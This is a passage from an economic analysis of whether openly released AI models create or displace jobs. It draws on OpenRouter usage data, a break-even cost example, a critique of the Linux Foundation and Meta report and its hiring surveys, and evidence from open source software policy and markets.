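None of these platforms represents the whole market. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that OpenRouter carries about 2% of the world's token use, and they think its customers include an unusually large share of developers and other sophisticated users. A few models can also dominate the totals. In the week to December 7, one cheap DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the other nine models in the top ten of OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* combined.

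Even figures for the same platform depend on what researchers count. Nagle and Yue put the open share of OpenRouter's tokens between 15% and 30% for the summer of 2025. Demirer and colleagues describe the share in their introduction as consistently below 30%, but their detailed results show it reaching 45% in August and falling to 25% by December. The rise during 2026 is much larger than these discrepancies.

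The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens between early January and late November 2026. Open models had become dominant on the platform, but the shift to them accounts for only 28% of that fall, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's findings. Another 33% came from the reuse of stored input, for which sellers charge less, and 16% from a larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens.

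Over the same period, paid token use grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. Lower prices cannot explain all of this growth, because models also became more capable during the year and firms found new uses for agents. Calculating price elasticity from these totals alone would attribute all the growth to price and give a figure above 2, about twice the estimate by Demirer and colleagues. Since early October, spending has grown more slowly than token use.

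### Tokens, spending and labour

Open models' share of tokens is a poor measure of their effect on work, because the number of tokens in a task has little to do with the hours it saves. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October 2026, the average agent request on OpenRouter contained about 86,200 tokens, while the average request OpenRouter classed as human contained about 3,500. Agents sent 79% of all tokens in November but made 21% of the requests.

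Suppose a firm uses an open model to read its computer logs every night. This takes 900 million tokens a month at $0.20 per million, or $180. It also uses a closed model to draft letters to customers, which takes 100 million tokens at $5 per million, or $500. The open model processes 90% of the tokens but accounts for only 26% of the spending. All the staff hours saved come from the closed model, because staff used to spend 200 hours a month on the letters and nobody read the logs before.

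If the firm later moves the letters to the open model as well, the open share of tokens and spending rises to 100%, but the staff still save the same 200 hours. So a rising open share can mean that firms are automating more work, or only that they are paying less for automation they already had. The reversal on OpenRouter must include some of both, but the published shares do not show how much of each.

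Spending is a somewhat better measure, because firms presumably pay more where they expect more value. But it understates the role of a cheap model that does useful work. The effect of openness on jobs depends on what a firm would have done without that model, which spending doesn't show.

Usage data also miss models that people run themselves. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers sends no requests to OpenRouter and pays nobody by the token. Download counts don't measure this use either, because one downloaded copy may handle millions of requests while another is never used. Nagle and Yue consider a complete measurement nearly impossible. OpenRouter's records also leave out large firms that buy closed models directly from the developer, so its figure for the open share is not necessarily too low.

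### A break-even example

A firm decides whether to automate a task by comparing the cost of doing it by hand with the full cost of automating it, which includes more than tokens. Suppose a task takes a clerk ten minutes and costs the employer $2.00, or $12 an hour. Connecting a model to the firm's systems and checking its output together cost $1.00 per task. Tokens cost $0.60 per task with a closed model and $0.10 with an open one.

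The full cost is therefore $1.60 with the closed model and $1.10 with the open one, and the firm saves money by automating the task with either. The open model's tokens are 83% cheaper, but the finished task is only 31% cheaper. If shorter tasks cost as much to automate, the choice of model determines whether automation saves money only for those that cost between $1.10 and $1.60 when a worker does them.

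| Time by hand | Cost by hand | Cost with closed model | Cost with open model | With closed models only | With open models too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $2.00 | $1.60 | $1.10 | Automated | Automated |
| 7 minutes | $1.40 | $1.60 | $1.10 | Done by hand | Automated |
| 5 minutes | $1.00 | $1.60 | $1.10 | Done by hand | Done by hand |

Tasks that cost between $1.10 and $1.60 by hand, and so take between five and a half and eight minutes, also become worth automating. Even if tokens were free, the limit would fall only to five minutes, because the firm would still have to pay for integration and checking.

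If the open model's mistakes add two and a half minutes to the clerk's checking, the extra wages cancel the $0.50 saved on tokens. A small difference in reliability could therefore justify continuing to pay for a closed model, even when an open one does as well on public tests.

Now suppose the firm runs the open model itself and hires two engineers to do so, at a total cost of $400,000 a year. Each ten-minute task costs $0.50 less than with the closed model, so the savings cover the engineers' cost at 800,000 tasks a year. Doing those tasks by hand would take about 133,000 hours, or 70 person-years at 1,900 hours each.

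Compared with its past, the firm has two more engineers and 70 fewer person-years of clerical work. Openness created the engineering posts but did not cause the clerical loss, because the closed model would have automated the same tasks at $1.60 each. The loss may also be smaller than 70 jobs. If the whole $1.00 for integration and checking goes to staff at the clerk's wage, it pays for five minutes of work per task, or 35 person-years. The firm would need that work with either model.

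Openness does reduce jobs if the firm also has tasks that are cheap enough to automate only with the open model. Suppose it handles 400,000 such tasks a year, each of which takes a person seven minutes. With only closed models, people would do them by hand, which takes about 25 person-years. With the open model, the firm automates them and needs at most 18 person-years of checking and integration. Counting the two engineers, the firm has 5 to 23 fewer jobs than it would with only closed models. Without the seven-minute tasks, openness would have added two jobs.

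Whether openness adds or removes jobs at such a firm therefore depends on how much of its work falls in that range. Cheaper output could also raise the firm's sales, as the demand formula describes, and bring back some of the lost jobs. The firm might not hire the engineers, because it could pay a hosting company to run the open model instead.

### How openness itself can affect jobs

The most obvious effect of open release is on prices, and it can lower the price of closed models too if their developers cut prices to keep customers. Nagle and Yue think this likely but cannot rule out other explanations for the prices they observed. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price while they were on sale, and that new versions often started at about the same price as the old ones. Buyers still got more for their money because the new versions were better. But closed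 developers may have improved their models mainly to compete with each other, in which case the improvements would have happened without open release.

Private and customised use could affect jobs even if open and closed models cost the same. Where no closed developer offers a suitable arrangement for confidential records or a neglected language, an open model allows work to be automated that otherwise would not be. A bank that runs its own model may need fewer clerks, but it also needs people to install and maintain the model. Platform data cover almost none of this use, so the size of the effect is unknown.

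Openness also lets new firms enter the market. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies selling model output on OpenRouter by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and most of the newcomers sold open models. OpenRouter's own count, which it may compile differently, rose from 78 to 131 over the following year. These companies employ people whose work depends directly on published weights. However, some were already cloud businesses, and strong price competition gives all of them a reason to keep their staff small, so the number of sellers is a poor guide to the number of jobs.

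Finally, when a firm uses an open model instead of a closed one, its spending moves from the model vendor to engineers and hosts. In the break-even example, the closed vendor would have received $480,000 for the tokens in 800,000 tasks. With the open model, the firm spends the same total, with $80,000 going to computing and $400,000 to its two engineers. The net gain in jobs is two minus the number of people the vendor would have employed with that $480,000. That number may be small if the vendor would have spent most of the money on chips and electricity.

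Jobs may also move to another country. Seven of the ten most used developers of open models on OpenRouter are in China, and together they account for 83% of all open-model tokens on the platform, according to 凤凰网. The closed-model companies that lose sales are mostly American. Engineers who run an open model for a firm in Canada or Germany can work in that country, wherever the model's developer is based.

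## The job-creation case made by the Linux Foundation and Meta

In May 2025 the Linux Foundation published *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, a report by Anna Hermansen and Cailean Osborne that Meta had commissioned. The Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open source projects. Meta donated one of them, PyTorch, a software library for building AI models. Hermansen and Osborne reviewed existing evidence from industry, universities and open source research, and presented openly released AI as good for both companies and workers.

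The Linux Foundation and Meta argue that many firms already use open models, which cost less than closed ones and which smaller firms adopt more readily than large firms do. They also argue that lower costs and easier access lead to savings and new products, and that firms that adopt AI are not cutting staff.

| Premise | Main figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms use open models widely | 89% of organisations that have adopted AI | Open source AI anywhere in their infrastructure |
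| Open models are cheaper | Two thirds of surveyed organisations | Beliefs about the cost of deployment |
| Smaller firms favour them | Higher adoption than at larger firms | Open source AI |
| Savings and innovation follow | Business unit costs down by over 50% | AI of all kinds |
| Firms are not cutting staff | Headcount cuts at 5% of organisations in 2023 and 2024 | AI of all kinds |

### Use, cost and small firms

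The 89% figure is a generous measure of use. Nagle, who summarised the report for the Foundation, says these organisations have open source AI "somewhere in their infrastructure", so they may include firms that reach a closed model through an open source library. He also reports that about 63% of companies actively use open models, which fits the premise better. Neither figure measures how much of a firm's work uses open models. A company that sorts its email with a small open model and buys everything else from OpenAI counts the same as one that uses only open models. This helps explain how open models could be so widely used in 2025 yet earn only about 4% of the revenue on OpenRouter.

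Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* uses the findings to promote the company's Llama models, which it names as an example of the open source AI driving growth. ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* reports objections to calling Llama open source, because its licence restricts users above a certain commercial scale. For employment, the licence matters less than the shift from open source AI in general to Llama. The 89% figure covers every kind of open source AI, and Llama's share of it could be large or small.

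The evidence on cost is mostly opinion. Two thirds of the organisations surveyed across industries worldwide believed that open source AI was cheaper to deploy. The belief is reasonable, since Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90% cheaper per token than closed ones with the same test scores. But deployment costs also include paying the engineers who connect and maintain a model, and a firm that has used only one kind of model can't easily compare total costs. The summaries differ on how many organisations chose open source AI to save money. In Nagle's version, nearly half of all organisations gave cost as a primary reason. In the body of Meta's account, only nearly half of the two thirds who thought it cheaper did so, or about a third of the whole sample.

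The best small-firm example is in Meta's *AI for all*, another sponsored article on Axios. WriteSea, a small company in Tulsa, Oklahoma, built an AI career coach on Llama. Its founder says it chose open models for their cost, their community of developers and the security of users' data. Meta adds that many small businesses could not have afforded such technology with closed models. If that is true of WriteSea, its jobs should count as jobs created by openness. But the claim has to be tested against the cheapest closed model that could do the work, and Nagle and Yue's estimate suggests that most users of open models would have paid only modestly more for such a model.

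Meta also says WriteSea's product helps people find a job in half the usual time. A shorter search helps the job seeker and may fill some vacancies sooner. But it doesn't necessarily raise employment, because the faster applicant may get a job that someone else would have gotten.

### The step from savings to jobs

A critic of open models could accept the first three premises and conclude that the models displace jobs, because if they are cheap, widely used and attractive even to small firms, more employers can afford to automate more tasks. The argument for job creation therefore depends on the last two premises, about what firms do with their savings and whether they cut staff. The figures for both come from research on AI in general.

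The claimed cost reductions of over 50% are in tension with the claim about staff. Pay is the largest cost in much office work, so a department that halves its total spending will usually have to employ fewer people. If the figure instead means that each unit of output costs half as much, the effect on staff depends on how much demand rises as prices fall, and the report's argument includes no estimate of that.

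Other evidence in the report has the same limitation. Nagle cites research finding that developers with access to GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, spent more time writing code and much less on project management, but Copilot was built on a closed OpenAI model. Meta quotes predictions by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could be worth $170–290 billion to advanced manufacturing and $150–260 billion to healthcare. These predictions are about AI in general, not open models specifically. Nagle supports the claim that openness encourages innovation with studies linking contributions to open source software to new startups and their growth, but those studies predate open language models.

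The report also associates AI skills with higher pay. Nagle puts the gain at "over 20%" and Meta at "up to 20%", although both describe the same report. A wage premium of either size would show that employers value these skills, but not how many people they employ. Workers can also use the same skills with closed models.

The report's summary and body make different claims about staff cuts. In the summary, Hermansen and Osborne say that 95% of hiring managers do not plan to reduce headcount because of AI. In the body, they say that AI reduced headcount at 5% of organisations in 2023 and 2024. The two percentages add up to 100, which suggests that the summary presents a finding about past cuts as one about future plans. An employer that made no cuts in 2024 may well have planned some for 2026.

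Even with the more careful wording, the 95% includes every firm where AI made no difference and firms that would have hired more people without it. So the finding is evidence against widespread layoffs in those two years, but it doesn't show how many jobs firms created or failed to create.

Meta made a similar case for Canada the next year. Its *AI Forecast to Power a Decade of Economic and Job Growth* (2026) says that nearly 90% of Canadian firms that use AI report no job losses, and forecasts that adoption will create more than 35,000 roles over five years. Both figures again concern AI as a whole, though the paper separately credits open models with lower costs and faster integration. The forecast gain is also small. Canada has roughly 21 million people in work, so it amounts to about one new role for every 600 existing jobs. If the remaining firms, a little over 10% of those using AI,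 did lose jobs, a few large employers among them could offset that gain.

Hermansen and Osborne acknowledge that much of the evidence is missing. In their conclusion, they name five subjects for further research, which Nagle sets out: how open models affect the wider AI market, including the services and applications around them; what return countries and companies get from investing in open infrastructure; whether openness leads to more startups, patents or efficient research; how the costs of open and closed systems compare across industries, regions and sizes of firm; and how open models affect workers. The argument for job creation needs answers to nearly all of these questions, including the comparison of costs. In describing the proposed research on workers, Nagle doesn't mention the number of jobs.

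### What technical employers reported

The Foundation published more direct evidence on hiring in June 2025. For *2025 State of Tech Talent*, Gerosa and Lawson (2025) surveyed 556 people worldwide who hire, train or manage technical staff. They calculated a "net hiring effect", the percentage of organisations where AI increased headcount minus the percentage where it reduced headcount. The effect was 18 points for 2024 and 21 for 2025, with 23 projected for 2026. It was positive in every region, at 19 points in the United States and Canada, 16 in Europe and 21 in Asia-Pacific.

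For 2025, 2.7 times as many organisations expanded because of AI as cut staff. With the net figure of 21, this implies that about 33% expanded, 12% cut and the rest saw no change. The calculation excludes those who did not know or to whom the question did not apply, who made up 12% to 29% of respondents, depending on the year. The survey appeared in mid-2025, so part of that year's figure must be a forecast.

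Respondents also described AI's effect on particular kinds of technical work during 2024.

| Technical role | Organisations reporting an increase | Organisations reporting a decrease | Net hiring effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific roles | 57% | 3% | +54 |
| Software development | 32% | 8% | +24 |
| Technical management | 28% | 9% | +19 |
| IT operations | 25% | 12% | +13 |
| Quality assurance and testing | 24% | 12% | +12 |
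| Entry-level technical posts | 24% | 18% | +6 |

The increased demand for AI specialists is unsurprising, and some of those posts may be old ones with new titles. The increase in software development is more informative, because many people expected AI to replace programmers first. Entry-level posts came closest to an even split. In the same survey, 24% of organisations said AI tools had automated many tasks that junior staff used to do, and 33% said their developers now spent significant time reviewing AI-written code. This reviewing is a new task, but in these firms it has gone to existing staff.

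The net hiring effect counts organisations regardless of their size. Among 100 organisations matching the 2025 figures, 33 would expand and 12 would cut staff, for a net hiring effect of +21. If each expansion added five people and each cut removed 20, the group would gain 165 jobs and lose 240, so employment would fall by 75. With small cuts and large expansions, the same +21 would go with a big increase in jobs. Gerosa and Lawson claim in a heading that AI creates more jobs than it eliminates, but showing this would require headcounts, which the percentages do not provide.

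The Foundation's own surveys also differ on how common cuts were. Gerosa and Lawson cite its 2024 study of generative AI, in which 19% of organisations were hiring more because of the technology and 14% were downsizing. The net effect is five points, compared with Gerosa and Lawson's own figure of 18 for the same year. The 14% is nearly three times the 5% that Hermansen and Osborne report for 2023 and 2024. The surveys may have used different questions and samples, but the spread is a reason not to rely heavily on any one percentage.

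A larger problem for any claim about the economy is that the respondents manage technical staff and were asked only how AI had affected the technical workforce. Suppose a phone company hires ten engineers to install a customer-service assistant and then closes a call centre with 200 staff. The manager who hired the engineers could truthfully report an increase in software jobs, and the call centre's closure would not appear in the survey. Nor would a freelance translator's loss of work, because no employer counted the translator as staff.

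Technical work is also a small part of the labour market. Software developers hold less than 2% of US jobs, and some occupations that OpenAI rates at high risk, such as telemarketing, are not technical. New jobs will probably appear first at technical employers, because someone has to build and maintain the systems. A survey of these employers is useful for measuring that demand, but it will tend to miss job losses among people who used to do the work the systems now do.

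The 2025 survey asked about AI without distinguishing open models from closed ones, so it can't show what openness contributed. It does cover open source as a way to attract and keep staff, and 84% of organisations said that an open source culture helped them retain people. That finding is about how firms work and whom they recruit, and a programmer who enjoys contributing to open source projects may still build on a closed model.

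The 2026 European edition links openness to hiring slightly more directly. Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Report Indicates AI Driving Tech Hiring* says that European organisations are turning to open source technology and communities to implement AI and build secure capabilities they control. Security and privacy concerns had become the main barrier to adopting new technology, whereas in the 2025 global survey the main barrier was budgets. These concerns could favour models that firms run themselves, which need local engineers. Thierry Carrez, who manages the Foundation's European arm, linked digital sovereignty to local technical talent, but said that AI's impact on the market for that talent "needs to be properly assessed".

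### Where the 6% figure comes from

Meta makes a more specific claim about jobs in its advertising. In *AI for all*, it says that firms that adopt AI have about 6% higher employment growth over five years than firms that don't. Meta gives no source for the figure, which appears under a point about how open models help workers and create jobs.

The figure almost certainly comes from Hampole and colleagues, whose study, mentioned earlier, found lower demand for labour in tasks more exposed to AI. They followed publicly traded companies from 2014 to 2023 and found 6% higher employment growth over five years where AI use was one standard deviation greater. A standard deviation measures how widely firms vary, so the result compares firms that use AI more with firms that use it less, whereas Meta presented it as a comparison between adopters and non-adopters. The change may have begun as an attempt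 at plain English. *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market*, Murray's article for the business school where one of the researchers works, describes the same result as the effect of "a large increase in AI use".

Hampole and colleagues measured AI use by identifying, from résumés, employees who put AI into practice and what they used it for. They did not compare firms that used open models with firms that used closed ones. They also say that their data largely exclude generative AI, which includes language models, because the data end in 2023. Meta released the first Llama model in February of that year, so the firms could not have used Llama for most of the period studied.

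The researchers caution against reading the 6% as evidence that AI complements workers' tasks. In their account, AI makes a firm more productive and the firm then expands, even as its demand for some occupations falls. Some of that growth can come from taking business from competitors. Murray cites food service jobs, which lost ground because their employers rarely use AI and so grow more slowly. A firm can therefore employ 6% more people than it otherwise would, but this doesn't mean the economy gains that many jobs. The study found that AI's overall effect on employment was muted.

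### What the authors could answer

Hermansen and Osborne could fairly reply that hiring managers know things that official statistics don't yet show. A manager who gets approval for a new post knows about the demand immediately, but the job enters payroll records only when someone starts work, and researchers may need another year to collect and analyse the data. During a rapid change, a survey of hiring managers could pick up a new kind of job well before other sources do.

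Later evidence gives this reply some support. In the 2025 survey, far more organisations reported that AI had increased their software development staff than reported a decrease. Bessen's count of US software developers has also risen since ChatGPT appeared, though the rise had causes besides AI. Managers' reports about their own teams therefore deserve some weight, but managers know much less about jobs in other departments or at competing firms.

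Hilary Carter, who leads research at the Foundation, makes a related argument in an interview with TFiR, a technology news site. She describes technical teams as "woefully understaffed" in AI, cybersecurity and the control of cloud costs. In Gerosa and Lawson's survey, 68% of organisations were short of staff in AI and machine learning and 65% in cybersecurity. These firms would presumably employ more people if they could find them, but a shortage doesn't add to employment until someone fills the post. Firms can also end a shortage without creating a job by retraining existing staff, which the survey found they strongly prefer to external recruitment. The Foundation sells technical training and certification, so it benefits when employers see retraining as the answer.

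Meta's sponsorship alone is a weak objection to the report. Meta had a commercial reason to commission it in 2025, and still has one. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reports that the company launched a new family of open models that August, along with a 6,500-word essay in which Mark Zuckerberg argued for American open source AI. But a commercial motive does not make the report's percentages false. Hampole and colleagues' 6%, for example, is no less sound because Meta quoted it. A report written only to advertise Llama would also probably not have listed so many unanswered questions. Meta's interest better explains the report's wording, such as its preference for 95% without planned cuts over 5% with actual ones.

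The Linux Foundation's *Tech Jobs Redefined* (2025) says that the report for Meta and the 2025 talent survey "must be read together". This is probably the best way to defend the argument, because only the Meta report has figures on the use of open source AI and only the survey has figures on hiring. Together they show that many firms use open source AI and that many technical employers have hired because of AI, but both findings would still be true if closed models had caused all of the hiring. To find out whether open models caused any of it, the Foundation would have to ask the same employers which models they use, how much they use them and how many people they have hired or let go as a result.

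## What open source software did for firms and jobs, and whether models are alike

Supporters of open models often cite as a precedent open source software, which programmers have shared freely since the 1980s. Researchers have measured its effects on firms and, in a few cases, on employment. The Linux Foundation's report for Meta draws on some of this research.

### France's procurement policy of 2012

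In September 2012 the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, signed a directive meant to save money by telling government departments to consider free and open source software whenever they bought new technology or made major changes to old systems. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, used the directive as a natural experiment because it suddenly raised demand for open source software in one country.

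Nagle compared France with 20 other countries that belong to both the EU and the OECD, using data from GitHub, the website where most open source projects keep their code. He estimated the policy's effect by subtracting the average change in the other countries' contributions to open source projects from the change in France's, a method called difference-in-differences. He also built a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of the other countries, which averaged 20,659 contributions a month before the policy, compared with 20,656 for the real France. After the policy, the real France was ahead of the synthetic one in most months. Nagle estimated from his regressions that the policy added about 50,000 contributions a month.

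Italy passed a very similar law in August 2012, but officials largely ignored it, and Nagle found no measurable rise in Italian contributions. The French increase is therefore unlikely to be the result of a general trend that led both countries to pass such laws.

He then estimated what the extra activity did for the French economy.

| Outcome | Estimated effect per year | French total in 2012 | Change |
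|---|---|---|---|
| New IT start-ups | 23 to 42 more | 229 | +9% to +18% |
| People in IT jobs | 42,384 to 90,066 more | 642,000 | +6.6% to +14% |
| Applications for US software patents | 14 to 42 fewer | 266 | −5% to −16% |

The study's baseline suits a question about openness because French departments used software both before and after 2012, and the policy changed how much of it was open.

The job estimate is much weaker than the one for contributions. Nagle calculated that the policy brought at least 883 first-time contributors a year to GitHub, and that each was associated with 48 to 102 additional IT jobs. He attributes this very high ratio to GitHub not hosting every project and to the policy also leading more firms to use open source software. The new start-ups can't account for much of it, since 42 companies with 20 employees each would provide only 840 jobs. The regression explains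 how many people worked in IT in a given year, so the result is best read as a higher level of employment, not as 42,000 or more further jobs every year.

The Italian check covers contributions, not jobs. Because France is the only treated country, the estimated effect of the policy also includes anything else that helped French IT after 2012, such as La French Tech, a programme the government launched in 2013 to promote start-ups. None of Nagle's control variables captures that programme. The estimate also covers only IT jobs in France. One unstated aim of the directive was to rely less on American commercial software, so some of the jobs gained in France may have been lost in America.

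### More start-ups, but no clear rise in employment

Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023) looked for a similar effect around the world in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*. In the 2020 version, they estimated that a 1% increase in a country's GitHub contributions led to 0.1% to 0.5% more new technology companies there and 0.6% more financing deals. The published version adds that countries need a skilled workforce to benefit. To test whether the link was causal, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that should affect start-ups only through open source activity. They conclude that they "cannot reject a causal interpretation", which is a weaker claim than saying they proved causation.

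The number of start-ups is a poor guide to the number of jobs. WhatsApp, which relied heavily on open source software, had only 55 employees when Facebook bought it for $19 billion. *Open Source Innovation by Software Startup Firms* (2025) found that American software start-ups active in open source were more likely to be acquired or to sell shares to the public. Those outcomes benefit founders and investors, but they are also a poor guide to employment, because an acquired company may grow or shrink.

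Blind, Böhm and colleagues (2021) directly tested the effect on employment in *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence*. The study is better known for estimating that EU companies invested about €1 billion in open source software in 2018, with an impact on the European economy of €65 billion to €95 billion. The European Commission's press release, *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021), also reports a prediction that 10% more contributions would add 0.4% to 0.6% to GDP and bring more than 600 additional technology start-ups a year.

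The €65–95 billion range is the estimated value to the EU of a 10% increase in open source activity, not of all open source software. Blind and colleagues estimated that 10% more contributions would raise the EU's GDP by 0.4%, and that 10% more contributors would raise it by 0.6%. The EU's GDP in 2018 was about €15.9 trillion, so these percentages come to roughly €63 billion and €95 billion. The study puts the ratio of benefits to costs at slightly above 4 to 1 once hardware and other capital costs are included, so dividing the range by €1 billion would overstate the return on investment.

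The start-up prediction is based on Wright and colleagues' model. Blind and colleagues found in their own regressions that contributions from the rest of the world increased the number of new IT companies in a country, but the country's own contributions had no significant effect.

In data from 2000 to 2018, they found no robust positive effect on total employment or on the share of people who work in IT. In one version of the model, 1% more contributors in the rest of the world raised employment in Europe by about 0.03%, but this result disappeared when they measured code contributions instead of contributors. The researchers were not surprised, because company surveys show that firms use open source software partly to save labour costs and to cope with a shortage of developers. Their executive summary likewise says that the benefits come mainly from openness and lower labour costs, and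 less from additional revenue.

The European result doesn't necessarily contradict the French study. A government that changes its purchasing creates immediate demand for people who can install and maintain the new software, whereas a rise in code contributions may create little such demand. But the two results don't support a general rule that open source software adds jobs. The European study deserves more weight on that point because it covers more countries and includes total employment.

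The gains also cross borders. Blind and Schubert (2023), in *Estimating the GDP effect of Open Source Software*, estimate that the average country's GDP would be 2.2% lower in the long run if nobody contributed to open source software. The exact figure is doubtful because it extrapolates from ordinary changes in contributions to their complete removal. They also found that contributions from elsewhere raised a smaller country's GDP, while its own contributions reduced it because the country paid for work that everyone could use. A country can benefit from open source software without producing much of it, and the same may be true of models.

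### Why $8.8 trillion is not a measure of jobs

*The Value of Open Source Software*, by the economists Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, values widely used open source software at $4.15 billion on the supply side and $8.8 trillion on the demand side, according to BetaNews' *Putting a value on open source* (2024). The first figure is roughly what it would cost to write the software once, and the second is what it would cost if every firm that uses the software had to write it for itself.

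Suppose a programmer spends a year writing a program that costs $100,000 in wages, and 2,000 firms use it. Its supply-side value is $100,000 and its demand-side value is $200 million, but writing it provided one year of work. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou based the price on wages and took the number of users from two sources. According to the Open Logistics Foundation, one covers open source components in the software that companies sell, and the other covers those in company websites. Their demand-side estimate of $8.8 trillion counts the average dollar of programming about 2,100 times.

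The demand-side value thus estimates the work that firms do not have to pay for. Few firms would rebuild all their free software themselves, so the estimate overstates how many programming jobs free software prevents. In *Questioning the value of open source software*, a critic points out that firms could buy software instead, and that companies would step in to sell it. A vendor could write a program once and sell it 2,000 times.

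*The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) estimates that about 3,000 programmers produced 96% of the software's demand-side value, which it puts at between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion. A few people can therefore create something very useful without employing many others.

### How companies earn money from free software

Red Hat is the classic example of a business built on software that anyone can copy. Its main product is a version of Linux, a free operating system. Customers pay a subscription for tested releases, security updates and help when something breaks. Banks and airlines buy it because an outage costs them far more than the subscription. Red Hat had more than 13,000 employees when IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019.

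Other companies make money by hosting free programs or customising them for clients. Some give software away because it helps them sell something else, such as computers or a paid version with more features. *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* describes how free release can speed up adoption and so increase demand for commercial products that complement the software. In the survey by Blind and colleagues, several small companies said that more than half their revenue came from open source software, particularly from services. More than 900 companies and developers responded, but only about 100 answered every question.

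Red Hat's headcount does not subtract jobs lost at other companies. Linux took customers from companies that sold their own operating systems, and some of those companies' engineers lost work. Sharing software can also reduce the number of programmers needed to work on it. Blind and Schubert recount an argument that IBM found it more profitable to help develop Apache, a free program for running websites, than to maintain its own program, because others shared the cost.

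Selling support is not a secure business either. BetaNews notes that support revenue no longer sustains some open source companies now that cloud services offer an alternative. A cloud provider can host the same free program and collect the revenue without having written the software.

Free software also requires paid work on the customer's side. Nagle (2019), in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, found that a 1% increase in the use of free software raised productivity by 0.002% to 0.008%, but only at firms that already had the right complements. Cerquera and Müller (2009), in *Open Source, ICT Infrastructure and Firm Performance*, found no productivity gain among German firms that used open source software on their servers, and a loss among those that used open source operating systems on their PCs. They attribute this to the cost of implementation, some of which goes to wages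 for the technicians who install the software.

### Where open models resemble software

Open models share the features that made this business possible. If the licence allows it, anyone with the weights can copy them without paying the developer for each copy. A hospital can adapt a model to its own records. Customers can change supplier without changing the model, because several companies can host it. The French directive listed adaptation and competition between suppliers among its reasons for preferring open source software.

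Open models also resemble open source software in making it easier for small firms to enter a market. A start-up needs less money if it doesn't have to write an operating system or a database, and it saves far more if it doesn't have to train a language model. The growing number of companies that sell open models' output on OpenRouter fits this pattern. However, a start-up can also begin by paying a closed developer a few dollars for tokens. Founders who used commercial software in 2005 often had to pay for a licence upfront, so choosing open source reduced their initial costs more than choosing an open model does now.

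Firms may also gain less from contributing to open models than from contributing to open source software. *Contributing to Growth*, a study of software firms backed by venture capital, found that those that contributed to open source projects grew more because contributing helped them influence the code, impress investors and possible buyers, and engage clients, not because it cut their software costs. Most firms that use an open model just download it. They can publish their own fine-tuned versions or improve the tools for running it, but they usually can't correct a fault in the original weights and send the correction back, as programmers do with code.

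### Where the comparison breaks down

Once a firm has installed an ordinary program, running it again costs almost nothing. A language model needs substantial computing for every answer, so using it costs money even when copying it is free. In the earlier break-even example, the firm still spent $0.10 per task on the open model. Hosting companies can sell this computing, which helps explain why so many appeared so quickly. But much of the money goes to chips and electricity, so a dollar spent on open models probably supports fewer service jobs than a dollar spent on Red Hat's subscriptions.

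Open source software and open models differ even more in what they cost to produce. In Blind and colleagues' sample of the most active European companies, firms with 50 or fewer employees made almost half of the contributions. Individuals can contribute too. Nagle gives the example of Frédéric Bardeau, a French communications consultant with no IT experience, who opened a GitHub account in March 2013. A month later he founded Simplon.co, which teaches programming for free to refugees, the long-term unemployed and others. Nagle attributes the rise in IT jobs partly to people learning to program by contributing to projects.

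Few people can learn to train a large language model in this way, because training one takes thousands of processors. They can learn by fine-tuning smaller models and by working on the surrounding tools, many of which are open source software in the ordinary sense. But the supply of new models depends on a few companies. Volunteers can keep developing an open source program after a company abandons it, whereas users of a model whose developer stops publishing weights keep the old version but usually can't afford to build its successor. Meta's closed release in April 2026 showed how quickly a developer can change course, although the company returned to open models in August.

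For employment, the most important difference is that a language model can do some of the work its own adoption creates. Ordinary software automates tasks too, and payroll programs replaced many clerks. But Linux could not answer a customer's question, write the code that connected it to an old database, or explain to a new user why the printer had stopped working. People did that work, and demand for it grew as Linux spread. A language model can do part of each of these tasks, which could also hurt companies that sell services around open source software.

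Bessen's figures for the United States show that this has not stopped the growth in software jobs so far. But supporters of open models can't assume that each new installation will need as many people as a Linux installation did. This difference also applies to closed models, so it weakens the comparison with open source software but doesn't show that openness eliminates jobs.

### Start-ups and hiring after open model releases

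No study published since 2025 appears to have measured how many start-ups open model releases created, either by comparing countries, as Wright and colleagues did, or by comparing founders with and without access to open models. Recent research on start-ups and open source concerns software. There is one direct comparison of hiring, based on job postings at firms exposed to open and to closed models.

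Part of the difficulty is that open models have no obvious equivalent of the French experiment. The directive applied to one country, which left 20 others for comparison, but a developer usually releases weights to the whole world on the same day. Researchers would need to find groups for whom openness matters to different degrees. For example, they could compare new companies in fields where confidentiality requirements exclude most closed models with those in other fields, before and after a major release. To learn about jobs, they would also have to track employment at those companies and their competitors.

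## How many new jobs have appeared around AI, and where

The best-known count of new AI jobs comes from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In January 2026, LinkedIn announced that AI had created 1.3 million jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2025, and that data centres had added over 600,000 in a single year (*Building a Future of Work That Works*, 2026). Neither figure separates open models from closed ones.

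### What LinkedIn counted

Data annotators, who label training material or grade a model's answers, account for 774,000 of the 1.3 million new jobs, or nearly three fifths. The other 533,000 are AI engineers, heads of AI, AI forensic analysts and forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation to fit AI into its systems. LinkedIn calls the total a wave of "highly skilled jobs", but annotation ranges from marking objects in photographs to checking legal arguments.

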